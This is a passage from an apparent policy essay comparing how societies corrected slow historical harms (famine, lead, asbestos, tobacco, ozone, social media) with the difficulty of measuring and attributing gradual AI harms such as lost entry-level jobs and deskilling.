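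Brazil's government came closer to such an experiment. In 2003 it began choosing municipalities by public lottery and auditing how they had spent federal money. A team of ten to fifteen auditors spent about ten days in each place, and the government published a summary of their findings. *Exposing Corrupt Politicians* (Ferraz and Finan, 2008) studied 373 mayors who could stand for a second term in 2004. The lottery had decided which municipalities were audited before the election and which afterwards. People in the second group voted without the audit findings, so their votes showed what would have happened in the first group without an audit.

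On average, the audits made no significant difference to re-election, but voters reacted in opposite ways depending on what the auditors found. Publishing an audit before the election reduced the mayor's chance of winning by seven percentage points, or 17 percent, if it reported two corrupt violations, and by almost fourteen points if it reported three. Local radio strengthened the effect in both directions. In places with one station, two violations reduced the mayor's chance by eleven points, and in towns with local radio, a finding of no corruption raised it by seventeen. Voters seem to have expected some corruption and punished only the mayors who were more corrupt than they expected.

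The sample is small and the estimates are rough. The seven-point figure comes from an analysis that excludes eleven municipalities with more than five violations, and even then the result is only marginally significant. Later work makes the general finding more credible. *Do Government Audits Reduce Corruption?*, by Avis, Ferraz and Finan, found that previously audited municipalities later had 8 percent less corruption and a 20 percent higher likelihood of legal action, so courts were involved as well as voters.

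The Brazilian voters had unusually good information. Professional auditors had looked for the harm, counted it and linked it to a named person, whom the voters could remove a few months later. Customers of a chatbot company cannot vote out whoever is responsible for a harm. A government could still copy the method by auditing a random sample of companies or schools for slow harms and publishing the results, but it would have to decide to do so before it had a scandal to justify the cost.

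### Famine and everyday hunger

The best-known claim about democracy's power to correct a harm concerns famine. In *Democracy as a Universal Value* (1999), the economist Amartya Sen stated that no substantial famine has ever occurred in an independent, democratic country with a relatively free press. He thought this was partly because famines are easy to prevent. They rarely threaten more than a tenth of a country's people, usually those who have lost the income to buy food. A government can hire these people for temporary public works so that they can buy what they need.

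A group that small cannot win an election alone. Sen argues that governments act because newspapers report the starvation, opposition parties use it against them, and the rest of the public is appalled. Rulers who don't face elections or public criticism are not under this pressure. Censorship can also leave them misinformed. During China's famine of 1958 to 1961, which killed between 16.5 and 29.5 million people by estimates that Besley and Burgess cite, local officials reported harvests that did not exist and no independent newspaper could contradict them. India's last major famine struck Bengal in 1943, four years before independence from Britain.

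Myhrvold-Hanssen's *Democracy, News Media, and Famine Prevention* (2003) challenges Sen's claim with the case of the Indian state of Bihar, which suffered severe hunger in 1966 and 1967 despite elections and a free press. It also objects that Sen's argument relies partly on assumptions about human motivation and not only on evidence. Other critics point to Malawi in 2002 and Niger in 2005, where people starved under elected governments. Sen's defenders can answer that these episodes were not "substantial", or that a country was not really a democracy, but too many such answers would make the claim true by definition. It can also be hard to decide which countries count as democracies. *Sen on famines and democracy* (2005), a post on the blog Crooked Timber, treats Robert Mugabe's Zimbabwe as democratic enough to test the theory. The government there harassed journalists and censored the press,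 but according to the post, the newspapers would still have reported a famine.

Democracies also tend to be richer than dictatorships, which could by itself explain their better record on famine. Sen answers that some poor countries with elections avoided famine too. In the early 1980s, food production fell more in Botswana and Zimbabwe than in Ethiopia and Sudan, but only Ethiopia and Sudan had famines. The evidence makes it likely that elections and a free press greatly reduce the chance of mass starvation, though it does not show that they always prevent it.

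Sen's second finding, which gets less attention, is that India did much less well against ordinary, continuing hunger in the same decades that it avoided famine. In a 1982 essay in The New York Review of Books, he credited the country with real progress, including a rise in life expectancy from 33 to 52 years. But a large part of the population was still undernourished, and this caused no uproar in the press or in parliament. In *Hunger and Public Action* (1989), Sen and the economist Jean Drèze estimated that India had almost four million more deaths a year than it would have had at China's death rate. At that pace, India lost more people to ordinary deprivation every eight years than China had lost in its famine.

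China's government had achieved its lower death rate by spreading basic health care and distributing food, without pressure from elections. China had no free press and had suffered the worse catastrophe, but it had reduced the slow harm more effectively. In *The Importance of Democracy*, a chapter of *Development as Freedom*, Sen (1999) argued that democracies deal well with disasters that are easy to understand and arouse immediate sympathy, while undernourishment, illiteracy and inequality between men and women need more explanation and more organised political effort. He did not conclude that dictatorship was better. He regarded democracy as an opportunity that people have to use, not an automatic cure.

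The data on Indian states fit this explanation. Besley and Burgess found that food distribution and disaster relief rose when harvests failed or floods came, but were unrelated to the level of poverty once they allowed for differences between states and years. They describe the two programmes as protection against sudden misfortune, with little power to redistribute.

Sen's contrast matters for the correction argument, which relies on slow harms leaving time to respond. India had decades to reduce everyday hunger, along with regular elections, independent courts and a free press, and everyone in the government knew that many citizens were hungry. Yet the same institutions that could respond to a famine within months left everyday hunger in place for generations. Slow harms give a society time to respond, but they lack the shock of a famine, which is much of what makes politicians act.

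India's record on chronic hunger could be too pessimistic a guide to AI harms. Hunger affects poor people with little influence, while the loss of office jobs would hit educated people who vote, write to newspapers and know lawyers. Ending hunger is also expensive, whereas a government could restrict a chatbot feature cheaply. On the other hand, Indian officials knew that hunger was a harm and what would relieve it. Officials dealing with chatbot dependence would have to establish both before they could act.

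India's institutions did not fail completely, either. Kerala had the highest newspaper circulation and the highest turnout of the sixteen states. Although its income was below average, it distributed more than twice as much food per person as the average state, in good years as well as bad. This is partly because Kerala grows little grain, but its record also suggests that an organised and well-informed public can keep up pressure on a government without a disaster.

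Courts eventually played a part as well. By the early 2000s, the Indian government held more than 50 million tons of surplus grain while about 350 million people went to bed hungry. Civil-liberties campaigners petitioned the Supreme Court in 2001, and within months it ordered state governments to serve cooked lunches in public primary schools. Drèze, who took part in the wider campaign, writes about the right to food in *Sense and Solidarity*. The campaigners succeeded partly because people could immediately grasp the image of full warehouses beside hungry villages, which made a chronic harm look like a scandal more than fifty years after independence.

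## How long did societies take to correct earlier slow harms?

Richer countries have often been as slow to correct other gradual harms as India was to correct everyday hunger. The table gives dates for five of these harms: working conditions in Britain's early factories, asbestos, lead in petrol, smoking, and the chemicals that thinned the ozone layer. The dates for asbestos and lead come mainly from the European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings*, a collection of case histories published in two volumes, in 2001 and 2013.

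| Harm | First credible evidence | First binding control | Effective control in most rich countries | Years from evidence to effective control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factory conditions | 1784 (doctors' report on a cotton mill) | 1802 (Britain) | 1870s to 1890s | About 100 |
| Asbestos | 1898 (British factory inspector) | 1931 (Britain) | 2005 | 107 |
| Leaded petrol | 1925 (US conference) | 1972 (West Germany) | About 2000 | 75 |
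| Tobacco | 1950 (studies of lung cancer patients) | 1965 (Britain and the United States) | About 2005 | 55 |
| Ozone-depleting chemicals | 1974 (chemists' calculation) | 1978 (United States) | 1996 | 22 |

A binding control here means a law or regulation that stayed in force. Effective control means that most rich countries had rules that ended people's exposure or cut it sharply. The date of effective control is a judgement, especially for tobacco, which is still widely sold. For factories, I date it by when western European countries had child labour limits enforced by inspectors. The United States had no lasting federal limit until 1938.

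### Lead and asbestos

In the early 1920s Thomas Midgley, a chemist at General Motors, found that a lead compound stopped car engines from knocking. Needleman and Gee describe what followed in *Lead in petrol 'makes the mind give way'*. Needleman was one of the scientists the lead industry later attacked, so he was not neutral, but much of the account rests on letters and public testimony. In October 1924, workers making the additive began to hallucinate and die. Newspapers printed pictures of men in straitjackets, and New York State banned the fuel.

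At a conference in Washington the following May, the Yale physiologist Yandell Henderson warned that conditions would "grow worse so gradually" that nearly everyone would be using leaded petrol before the government noticed. The manufacturer suspended sales while a committee examined 252 drivers, garage attendants and factory workers. After seven months, the committee found no good grounds for a ban, but it warned that longer exposure might cause disease and urged the government to keep investigating. The government did not, and for the next forty years the industry paid for all the research.

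That research hid the harm because it lacked an unexposed group for comparison. Robert Kehoe, the toxicologist who led it, found lead both in workers who handled the additive and in others at the same plant, and concluded that it was natural. When critics objected, he tested farmers in a remote Mexican village and found lead in them too, because they had also been exposed. Unexposed people became ever harder to find. By the late 1970s, according to the review *Environmental lead risk in the 21st century*, 99.8 percent of young American children had blood lead above the level at which the World Health Organization now advises intervention.

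Market competition didn't help, even though engineers, including Midgley, had already shown that alcohol blends also prevented knocking. In 1936 the US Federal Trade Commission ordered competitors to stop criticising leaded petrol, on the grounds that it was entirely safe.

The geochemist Clair Patterson had learned to keep traces of lead out of his samples while working out the age of the Earth. In 1965 he argued that the lead levels doctors called normal were caused by pollution. His group's measurements put them at about 600 times those of pre-industrial people. Then General Motors, which had sold its share of the additive business, announced that its cars would have catalytic converters to meet a new clean-air law. Lead ruins the platinum in a converter. In 1973 the US Environmental Protection Agency ordered oil companies, on health grounds, to reduce the lead in gasoline, and the courts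 upheld the order in 1976.

Europe's move to lead-free petrol also depended on some luck. Britain decided in 1983 to press for it after a campaign funded by a millionaire. With an election approaching, ministers accepted the proposal within half an hour of its publication. The European Commission was unenthusiastic until Britain won the backing of Germany, which wanted catalytic converters to save its dying forests. Nigel Haigh, who wrote the chapter's account of European policy, called it pure chance that the two concerns coincided.

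A simple blood test showed that the remedy worked. The average American child had 13.7 micrograms of lead per decilitre of blood in 1976 and 2.0 in 2000. But most of the damage to children's brains was permanent. McFarland, Hauer and Reuben (2022), in *Half of US population exposed to adverse lead levels in early childhood*, estimated that childhood lead exposure had lowered the IQs of Americans alive in 2015 by a total of 824 million points, an average of 2.6 per person and 5.9 for those born between 1966 and 1970. They had to infer exposure before 1976 from petrol sales, since no national survey had tested children's blood.

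The year 2000, when a European Union ban took effect with some exemptions, is a better estimate than the 1980s for the end of leaded petrol in rich countries. *Era of leaded petrol over* (2021), from the United Nations Environment Programme, says that most rich countries had banned it by the 1980s, but Needleman and Gee's chapter shows that unleaded petrol still had less than 30 percent of the market in France, Greece and Portugal in 1995.

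Correcting the harm from asbestos took even longer, largely because it kills so slowly. *Asbestos*, by Gee and Greenberg, begins with an 1898 report by Lucy Deane, one of Britain's first women factory inspectors, that the jagged dust was injuring workers' lungs. By 1918 insurers in the United States and Canada were refusing to cover asbestos workers, but this early market signal was later forgotten. In 1930 a British government study found lung disease in 66 percent of workers with at least twenty years in the industry. Britain introduced dust rules in 1931 but brought only two prosecutions under them between then and 1968.

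The cancers came later still. Mesothelioma, a cancer of the lining of the chest or abdomen, appears about forty years after a person first breathes in the fibres. Because factories gradually became less dusty, managers could always blame current deaths on past conditions and say that present conditions were safe, and nobody could prove them wrong for another twenty to forty years. Gee, who visited British plants in the 1980s as a trade union adviser, recalls workers pointing to the healthy pensioners at the annual party as evidence that the job was harmless, although the party included only those who had survived. Smoking made it harder to attribute lung cancer to asbestos, and industry cartels slowed the spread of substitutes.

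In 1982 a television documentary followed Alice Jefferson, a 47-year-old woman with mesothelioma who had worked at an asbestos plant for only a few months. The government responded by adopting measures that an official inquiry had recommended three years earlier. Gee and Greenberg expected 250,000 to 400,000 asbestos deaths in the European Union over the following decades. They also cite a study for Greenpeace which calculated that a Dutch asbestos ban in 1965 instead of 1993 would have avoided about 34,000 of an expected 52,600 victims.

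The length of both lags depends on the starting point. Someone who regards Henderson's warning as an informed guess could count from Patterson's 1965 paper, which puts the first limit on lead seven years later. Britain regulated asbestos within a year of the 1930 study. Needleman's study linking lead in children's teeth to lower IQ appeared in 1979, after several governments had acted. So governments sometimes moved quickly once they had good evidence. The longest delays came earlier, when people had reason to suspect a harm but no independent researchers were looking for proof.

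### Tobacco, ozone and the factories

In 1950 research teams in Britain and the United States compared lung cancer patients with other people and found that the patients were much more likely to be heavy smokers. American cigarette companies responded in 1954 with a statement in hundreds of newspapers saying that nobody had proved the link. One company's internal memo later described the strategy as "Doubt is our product". Smokers usually fell ill decades after they started, a large share of adults smoked, and governments collected taxes on cigarettes. In 1965 Britain banned cigarette advertising on television and the US Congress required warnings on packets, but strong measures such as smoke-free workplaces became common only in the 2000s.

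Several things helped societies act against smoking. Lung cancer is rare among people who have never smoked, so researchers could link it to smoking more easily than they could link lead to its harms. Evidence that smoke also harmed bystanders weakened the argument that smoking was a private choice, as John Dewey's theory of the public would predict. Lawsuits in the 1990s made the tobacco companies' internal documents public. Smoking fell from 42 percent of American adults in 1965 to about 11 percent in the 2020s. The US Surgeon General's 2014 report attributed more than 20 million premature deaths in the country since 1964 to smoking. Delay caused only some of those deaths, because many people would have smoked even under the strictest rules.

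The quickest correction was for chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), another of Midgley's inventions. These cheap, stable gases were used in refrigerators and spray cans. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland calculated that CFCs would rise into the upper atmosphere and destroy ozone, which protects people from ultraviolet light. The United States banned most CFC spray cans in 1978. Manufacturers then fought further controls, and little changed until 1985, when British scientists reported that the ozone over Antarctica was thinning severely every spring. Satellite maps soon showed the public the hole in the ozone layer. Governments signed the Montreal Protocol in 1987, and rich countries had largely stopped making CFCs by 1996.

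CFCs had nearly every feature that makes a slow harm easier to correct. Scientists could measure the ozone, a few large companies made most of the chemicals, and those companies could sell the substitutes. Because these features occurred together, we cannot tell from this case which mattered most. Recovery has still been slow because the gases remain in the atmosphere for decades, and scientists do not expect the Antarctic ozone hole to close until the 2060s. In *Nature* in 1996, Harry Slaper and colleagues estimated that even with controls, skin cancer in the United States and north-west Europe would peak around 2060 at almost 10 percent above its earlier level. Without any controls, they expected it to quadruple by 2100.

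In the factories, people could see the harm from the start. In 1784 doctors investigating a fever at a cotton mill near Manchester criticised the long hours and night work of the children there. Parliament limited apprentices' hours in 1802 but left enforcement to unpaid local visitors, and mill owners mostly ignored the law. Reform was slow partly because owners wanted cheap labour, many parents needed the wages, and most workers could not vote. The Factory Act of 1833 barred most textile mills from employing children under nine and created government inspectors to enforce it. The inspectors' reports gave reformers regular evidence, adding to the testimony that injured workers had given a parliamentary committee in 1832. Nobody kept the records needed to reliably estimate the total damage.

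Some employers wanted regulation. Needleman and Gee describe how the pottery owner Josiah Wedgwood, troubled by lead poisoning in his own works, asked the government to extend the 1833 Act to potteries so that he could protect his workers without losing business to less scrupulous rivals. Other owners objected, and the rules were not introduced until 1867, about thirty years later.

### Social media and adolescents

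Social media, Narayanan and Kapoor's example of slow regulation, is the closest recent case to AI. In 2011 the American Academy of Pediatrics published a report warning doctors about "Facebook depression" in teenagers who spent a lot of time on social media sites. Depression rates among American adolescents rose in the following years, and the psychologists Jean Twenge and Jonathan Haidt became the best-known advocates of the view that smartphones and social media were largely responsible.

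Other researchers disagreed. In 2019 Amy Orben and Andrew Przybylski analysed surveys of more than 350,000 adolescents and found that digital technology use explained at most 0.4 percent of the variation in their well-being. That average could hide serious harm to a minority. It also does not show which caused the other, because unhappy teenagers may spend more time online.

Facebook opened to American colleges at different times between 2004 and 2006. This let Luca Braghieri, Ro'ee Levy and Alexey Makarin compare students who already had it with similar students who did not. They found that students' mental health worsened after Facebook arrived. The result may not hold for thirteen-year-olds on today's apps, because the study covered college students using an early version of the site.

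Experiments in which individual teenagers give up Instagram also cannot show what would happen if a whole class gave it up. A girl who quits for a month still has friends who use it, and she may feel left out. Kehoe had a similar problem when he looked for people without lead, and researchers studying AI chatbots will have it wherever nearly everyone uses them.

Australia's parliament acted before researchers agreed. In 2024 it passed a law that requires the main social media platforms to take reasonable steps to keep children under sixteen from holding accounts, with fines of up to 49.5 million Australian dollars. The law took effect on 10 December 2025, fourteen years after the American doctors' warning. It has been in force for less than a year, too short a time to show whether adolescents are happier.

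In the United States, the courts acted first. Federal law protects companies from liability for what users post, so lawyers for a 20-year-old woman known as Kaley challenged the design of the apps, including features such as autoplay. In March 2026, a Los Angeles jury found that negligence by Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, and by YouTube was a substantial factor in harming her. It awarded her $6 million, half of it in punitive damages. According to ABC News' *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction* (2026), the judge refused a new trial in June and both companies appealed in July. The verdict could influence thousands of similar cases.

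A larger case ended in August, when Meta agreed to pay 47 states $17 billion (Ortutay, 2026, *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial*). It also agreed to cap children's daily use of Facebook and Instagram, stop notifications during school hours and strengthen its age checks. The states had sued in 2023, after an investigation prompted by newspaper reports in 2021. The payment equals about one month of Meta's 2025 revenue, so the design changes may matter more. Meta did not admit wrongdoing.

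A second Los Angeles trial, against Meta and Snap, began with jury selection on 28 October, and executives were due to testify in November. Reuters' *Meta, Snap Face Major US Legal Test of Youth Social Media Addiction* (2026) describes it as only the second trial in which individuals had sued over addictive design. One of the two plaintiffs, an 18-year-old from Mississippi, says that compulsive use contributed to her depression and self-harm. In ABC News' *Jury selection set to begin in Los Angeles* (2026), Meta responds that many things shape a young person's mental health, that she used TikTok far more than Meta's apps, and that her personal circumstances played a substantial part. Asbestos firms could similarly point to smoking as another cause of illness.

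Meta has also urged TikTok, YouTube and Snap to adopt the limits it accepted in August. Like Wedgwood, it would be better off if its competitors had to follow the same rules.

Courts, journalists and legislators responded to social media within about fifteen years, roughly as fast as the first controls on tobacco and faster than those on lead or asbestos. They could act without agreement among scientists because a jury needs to decide only what probably happened to one person. Still, someone who was 13 when the American paediatricians issued their warning was 28 when Meta settled. If the sceptics are right about causation, some of the correction will have addressed the wrong cause.

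### What the record leaves out

The table includes only harms that societies eventually brought under effective control, partly because these make good examples, so it can make correction look more likely than it is. Climate change has no date for effective control. In 1979 a panel of the US National Academy of Sciences estimated that doubling the carbon dioxide in the air would warm the planet by about three degrees Celsius. Forty-seven years later, global emissions remain close to their highest level ever.

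The table also omits harms that nobody has recognised. A historian compiling it in 1950 would probably have left out leaded petrol, because a scientific committee had found no reason to ban it and the question had dropped out of public health. The historian could have concluded from the remaining cases that societies usually notice slow poisons. Leaded petrol is in the table partly because a geologist had trouble with contaminated samples, and we cannot count the harms that no similar accident revealed.

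The sources can also make correction look slower than it was. *Late lessons*, as its title suggests, collects cases of late action, and people tend to forget prompt corrections. Few people now remember that in the 1950s new synthetic detergents covered rivers in Europe and America with foam. West Germany passed a law against the worst of these detergents in 1961, manufacturers switched to versions that bacteria could break down, and the problem had largely disappeared by the late 1960s.

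Some warnings also turn out to be wrong, and a fair history would include the cases where waiting was right. In the 2013 volume of *Late lessons from early warnings*, Steffen Foss Hansen and Joel Tickner examined 88 cases in which critics said governments had regulated a harmless product. They judged only four to be real false alarms. This suggests that governments rarely act too soon, but it does not show how many warnings officials ignored without harm, because historians seldom study those cases.

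Even with these gaps, very different governments corrected the same harms, an encouraging pattern that selection cannot easily explain. Prussia's absolute monarchy restricted child labour in factories in 1839, and the traditional account is that it did so partly because the army was short of healthy recruits. Nazi Germany compensated workers for lung cancer caused by asbestos from 1943, about four decades before Britain did. In China, *Important steps to improve translation from medical research to health policy* reports that doctors who found lead in Shanghai's children persuaded the government to begin phasing out leaded petrol in the city in 1997. The share of children with high blood lead fell from 57.8 percent to 25.7 percent in a year, and a national ban followed in 2000.

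The United Nations then helped poorer countries phase out leaded petrol. In 2002, 117 countries still used it, and the last, Algeria, stopped selling it in July 2021. Elections and a free press can speed up correction, but rulers who face neither may still have reason to act, such as wanting healthy soldiers and clever children.

Countries that phased out leaded petrol late, such as China, could move quickly because American and European scientists had already shown how lead harms children, refineries knew how to make petrol without it, and car makers had designed engines to run on unleaded petrol. A country facing an AI harm would have the same advantage only if another country had met that harm earlier and found a remedy. Leaded petrol took decades to spread around the world, but a new chatbot reaches most countries within months, so few will be able to learn from a country that dealt with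 the harm before them.

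## Can people see gradual AI harms while they build up?

When a new harm reaches every country at the same time, each has to spot it without help from the others. Spotting the harm from leaded petrol took decades, partly because the toxicologist Robert Kehoe had no unexposed people to compare with those he tested. To see a gradual AI harm, people have to do four things.

1. Measure a change, such as a fall in the number of young people working as programmers.
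2. Compare it with what would have happened anyway, since the number might have fallen without AI.
3. Attribute the difference to AI, and not to something else that changed at the same time.
4. Agree that it is a harm, because some people will see cheaper software where others see lost careers.

Entry-level jobs are the fairest test of the assumption that people can see gradual AI harms as they build up, because governments and payroll companies have counted workers for generations. Dozens of economists are also now looking for AI's effects in the data.

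### Measuring a change

In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) used payroll records from ADP, which runs payrolls for firms employing more than 26 million Americans. They followed a fixed set of these firms, with 3.5 to 5 million employees, up to June 2026, and sorted occupations into five groups by "exposure", meaning how many of their tasks a language model could speed up.

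Between ChatGPT's release in November 2022 and June 2026, the number of 22- to 25-year-olds in the two groups of jobs most exposed to AI fell by about 11 percent, while the number in the other three groups grew by about 10 percent. If the exposed jobs had kept pace, they would have had 110 young workers for every 100 they had in November 2022. They had 89, a shortfall of 19 percent, up from 15 percent a year earlier. There is no comparable gap among experienced workers.

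Total employment didn't show this because workers aged 22 to 25 make up less than a tenth of the sample. It grew by about 6 percent across these firms, and by about 4 percent even in the most exposed occupations. The firms also hired fewer young people rather than dismissing them at a higher rate. A dismissed worker knows what she has lost and can claim benefits or talk to a reporter, but an applicant who hears nothing back doesn't know whether AI was involved.

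Unemployment figures are bad at capturing harm to young people who never get hired into an occupation. *Advancing AI Capabilities and Evolving Labor Outcomes* (2025) finds fewer young people in occupations exposed to AI, but no rise in unemployment among young workers in those occupations. Statisticians usually classify unemployed people by their last job, so a graduate who never worked as a programmer would not be counted as an unemployed programmer.

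A September 2026 study by Fairlie and Wu, *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, looked at the summer months, when new American graduates start looking for work. Unemployment among graduates aged 22 to 25 was not significantly higher in summer 2026 than in the previous four summers. The official rate leaves out people who have not searched for a job in the past four weeks. Including people who hadn't searched but said they wanted a job raised the rate by nearly two percentage points, but there was still no significant increase in 2026.

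The Census Bureau's *Graduating into Disruption* (2026) found that among new graduates whose fields of study were most exposed to AI, initial employment fell by five percentage points and earnings by 13 percent, partly because more of them went into lower-paying sectors. These declines may not show up in overall employment figures, because a computer science graduate who takes a job in a shop counts as employed, and graduates in less exposed fields dilute the average.

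Gradual AI harms are easiest to measure where someone already records every transaction, but few professions keep such records. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an online marketplace for freelancers where, four months after ChatGPT's release, writing jobs had declined by 2 percent and writers' monthly earnings by 5.2 percent.

Without records, people often rely on what users notice about themselves, which can be badly wrong. In early 2025 METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI systems, ran a trial in which 16 experienced programmers worked on 246 tasks in software projects they knew well. METR decided at random whether they could use AI on each task. The programmers expected AI to cut their working time by 24 percent, and afterwards they believed the saving had been 20 percent, but they had taken 19 percent longer with AI than without it.

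The trial was small and its tools are long out of date, so it is weak evidence of how much AI speeds up programmers now. The gap between what the programmers believed and what was measured is more worrying, because they were experts judging their own work over a matter of hours. A lawyer would find it much harder to tell whether ten years of AI assistance had weakened her judgement, and she would have no timed measurements to check herself against.

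Several organisations keep databases of AI incidents, but Narayanan and Kapoor point out that these draw on news coverage and are therefore selective in the same way. The databases include a driverless car hitting a pedestrian, but not a thousand firms each taking on one trainee fewer. Trends in the number of entries are also hard to interpret, because a rise could mean that AI is doing more damage or that more reporters are covering it.

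### Comparing it with what would have happened anyway

The payroll study measures a gap between two groups of young workers, but the gap might have opened without AI. In *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT*, Frank, Javadian Sabet and colleagues (2026) think much of it opened without AI. They used American unemployment claims to estimate the risk of unemployment in each occupation. In occupations exposed to AI, that risk began rising in early 2022, months before ChatGPT came out, and levelled off after the release.

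The US Federal Reserve started raising interest rates sharply in the same period. When Frank and colleagues left interest rates out of their analysis, exposed jobs appeared to suffer a large extra effect in the months after ChatGPT's release, but when they accounted for rates, they found no significant extra effect. According to *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* (2026), Iscenko and Millet showed that exposed occupations cluster in industries hurt by expensive borrowing, such as finance and information, and that job advertisements for them were already declining before ChatGPT.

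Brynjolfsson and his co-authors accept that exposed and unexposed jobs diverged at times before ChatGPT, especially during the pandemic. But they reply that exposed jobs were back to roughly their pre-pandemic position by November 2022, and that the gap has kept widening long after interest rates peaked. Allowing for each occupation's sensitivity to interest rates barely changes their estimate. The other team measures unemployment claims instead, which mostly record people who lost a job, and Brynjolfsson and his co-authors don't find more job losses either.

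The evidence does conflict on graduates. Frank and colleagues studied more than ten million LinkedIn profiles and found that, even before ChatGPT appeared, people who graduated from 2021 onwards were entering jobs exposed to AI at lower rates than earlier classes. But their data on new jobs stop in December 2024, and much of the widening in the payroll data came later.

Education is a harder problem for the payroll study than interest rates. Among young workers, employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations fell by about 18 percentage points relative to the least exposed fifth. The difference halved to about nine points once the economists adjusted for the share of workers with degrees in each occupation. It fell to eight points, small enough that it could be due to chance, when they also adjusted for interest rates and remote work. Adjusting for education removes a false signal if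 the market for graduates weakened for a reason unrelated to AI, but it removes part of AI's effect if AI is best at the work graduates do. We can't tell which explanation is right from these numbers alone.

Frank and colleagues also argue that no single date separates the time before AI from the time after it, since AI systems improved continuously and employers may stop hiring because of what they expect AI to do next year. This difficulty applies to their own approach too.

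A Danish study avoids the problem of dates by comparing firms. In *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) surveyed 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces in 11 occupations, including accountants, journalists and programmers, and linked their answers to government records of pay and hours. Up to December 2024, workers who used chatbots had about the same earnings and hours as similar workers who did not, and the estimates rule out an average effect of more than 2 percent on either.

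Young workers' employment in exposed occupations also fell in Denmark, but firms that encouraged chatbot use did not cut back on young workers any more than other firms did. This is the best evidence against the simple explanation that companies adopt AI and then stop hiring beginners.

Comparing firms that promote chatbots with firms that don't gives weaker evidence against indirect harms to beginners. A firm that has never bought a chatbot might stop recruiting because its managers have read that AI will soon do the work, or because it has lost customers to a rival that uses one. In either case, AI would hurt beginners at both kinds of firm, and the comparison would show no difference. The groups also overlapped, since about 40 percent of workers had used chatbots at work even where their employer did nothing to promote them.

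When METR tried to repeat its trial, it had more trouble finding programmers willing to work without AI. The new experiment began in August 2025 and included 57 programmers. Some others declined to take part, and between 30 and 50 percent of those who did take part said they had held back some tasks because they might have to do them unaided. These were probably the tasks where AI helped most. Programmers returning from the first trial appeared to be 18 percent faster with AI, but the margin of error ran from 38 percent faster to 9 percent slower. In February 2026, METR called the figures unreliable and said it was redesigning the study. It also said AI had probably become more helpful since the first trial.

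METR could not find enough work done without AI to use as a comparison because people had come to prefer working with it. Researchers who study dependence or lost skills should expect the same problem. The best time to collect comparison data is before most people use a product, but that is also when there is least reason to suspect harm.

### Tracing it to AI

Employers' announcements show only some of the jobs lost to AI. According to Lichtenberg (2026), in *Goldman crunches the layoff math*, economists at the bank Goldman Sachs counted 208,000 layoffs that American companies attributed to AI between May 2023 and October 2026, or about 5,000 a month. The count includes only cuts that a company announced and blamed on AI, so it leaves out hiring freezes and teams that shrink as people leave. In June, Goldman's own model estimated a net loss of about 11,000 jobs a month in affected industries.

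The monthly counts of job cuts that companies attribute to AI swing far too much to track the technology. Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that helps dismissed workers find new jobs, recorded 38,579 announced cuts citing AI in May 2026, about two-fifths of all cuts that month. In October it recorded 1,265. *These states require companies to admit AI is taking your job* (Giella, 2026) reports that the number rose strongly again in November, when the companies citing AI included insurers and makers of consumer goods. Since AI cannot have stopped replacing people over the summer and started again in the autumn, the swings may well reflect executives changing their minds about how blaming AI would sound.

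Executives may also blame AI for job cuts they would have made anyway, which critics call "AI washing". Modernising the business sounds better to investors than having hired too many people during the pandemic.

Companies seem less likely to attribute layoffs to AI when reporting to the government than when speaking publicly. Employers in New York must notify the state before large layoffs. Since March 2025, the form has included a box for layoffs to which "technological innovation or automation" contributed, and companies that tick it must name the technology. National Law Review's *New York WARN Act* (2026) reports that more than 160 companies had filed notices by May 2026 and that none had ticked the box. Yet employers nationwide publicly attributed 142,393 job cuts to AI in the first eleven months of 2026, according to the figures Giella gives.

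AI may have caused no mass layoffs in New York, but the form is also vague about whether an answer is compulsory and whether AI has to be the only cause. Michael Goldfarb, an employment lawyer whom Giella interviewed, says that without clear guidance "a checkbox is only going to be a checkbox". Either way, an official looking at the state's data would conclude that nobody had lost a job to AI, while a newspaper reader would think well over a hundred thousand people had.

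A recession may make it even harder to tell which job losses AI caused. The Goldman economist Joseph Briggs finds that companies have historically saved their automation layoffs for downturns (Lichtenberg 2026, *AI could displace one in 11 workers, Goldman says*). If they do so again, many of the job losses will come when people can blame the recession instead.

Attribution should be easier in medicine, because hospitals keep good records and know when they bought a machine. In late 2021, four centres in Poland introduced AI that highlights suspicious growths on the screen during a colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel with a camera. Under the rules of a trial, doctors used it on some dates and not on others. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń et al., 2025) compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the system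 arrived and the three months after. The share of patients in whom doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, fell from 28.4 percent to 22.4 percent. All 19 doctors were experienced, with more than 2,000 colonoscopies each.

This looks like a loss of skill, or at least of alertness, within a few months. But the centres also became much busier, with 795 examinations in the first period and 1,382 in the second, and tired doctors miss more. Even with AI, doctors in the second period found adenomas in only 25.3 percent of patients, a lower rate than they had achieved unaided before. AI raises the detection rate in most trials, so something else may have been pulling it down, such as haste or a change in the patients. Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for patients' age and sex, but nobody has yet compared doctors who use AI for a year with equally busy doctors who do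 not, which would settle the question.

The Polish figures exist only because the trial required doctors to keep doing some examinations without AI. A hospital that used AI for every patient would have no way of noticing that its doctors had got worse.

Companion chatbots are the least settled case. In November 2026, 404 Media's *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* described a Gallup survey of more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries. A third had used AI as a companion, and those who used it as a friend reported more loneliness.

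A survey that questions people only once may find that chatbot users are lonelier, but it can't show why, because it doesn't show which came first. Chatbots may make people lonely, for example by taking up evenings they would have spent with friends. Lonely people may also be more likely to look for an artificial friend, and the survey would then show the same link even if the chatbot helped them. Or something else, such as depression or a move to a new town, could cause both the loneliness and the chatbot use.

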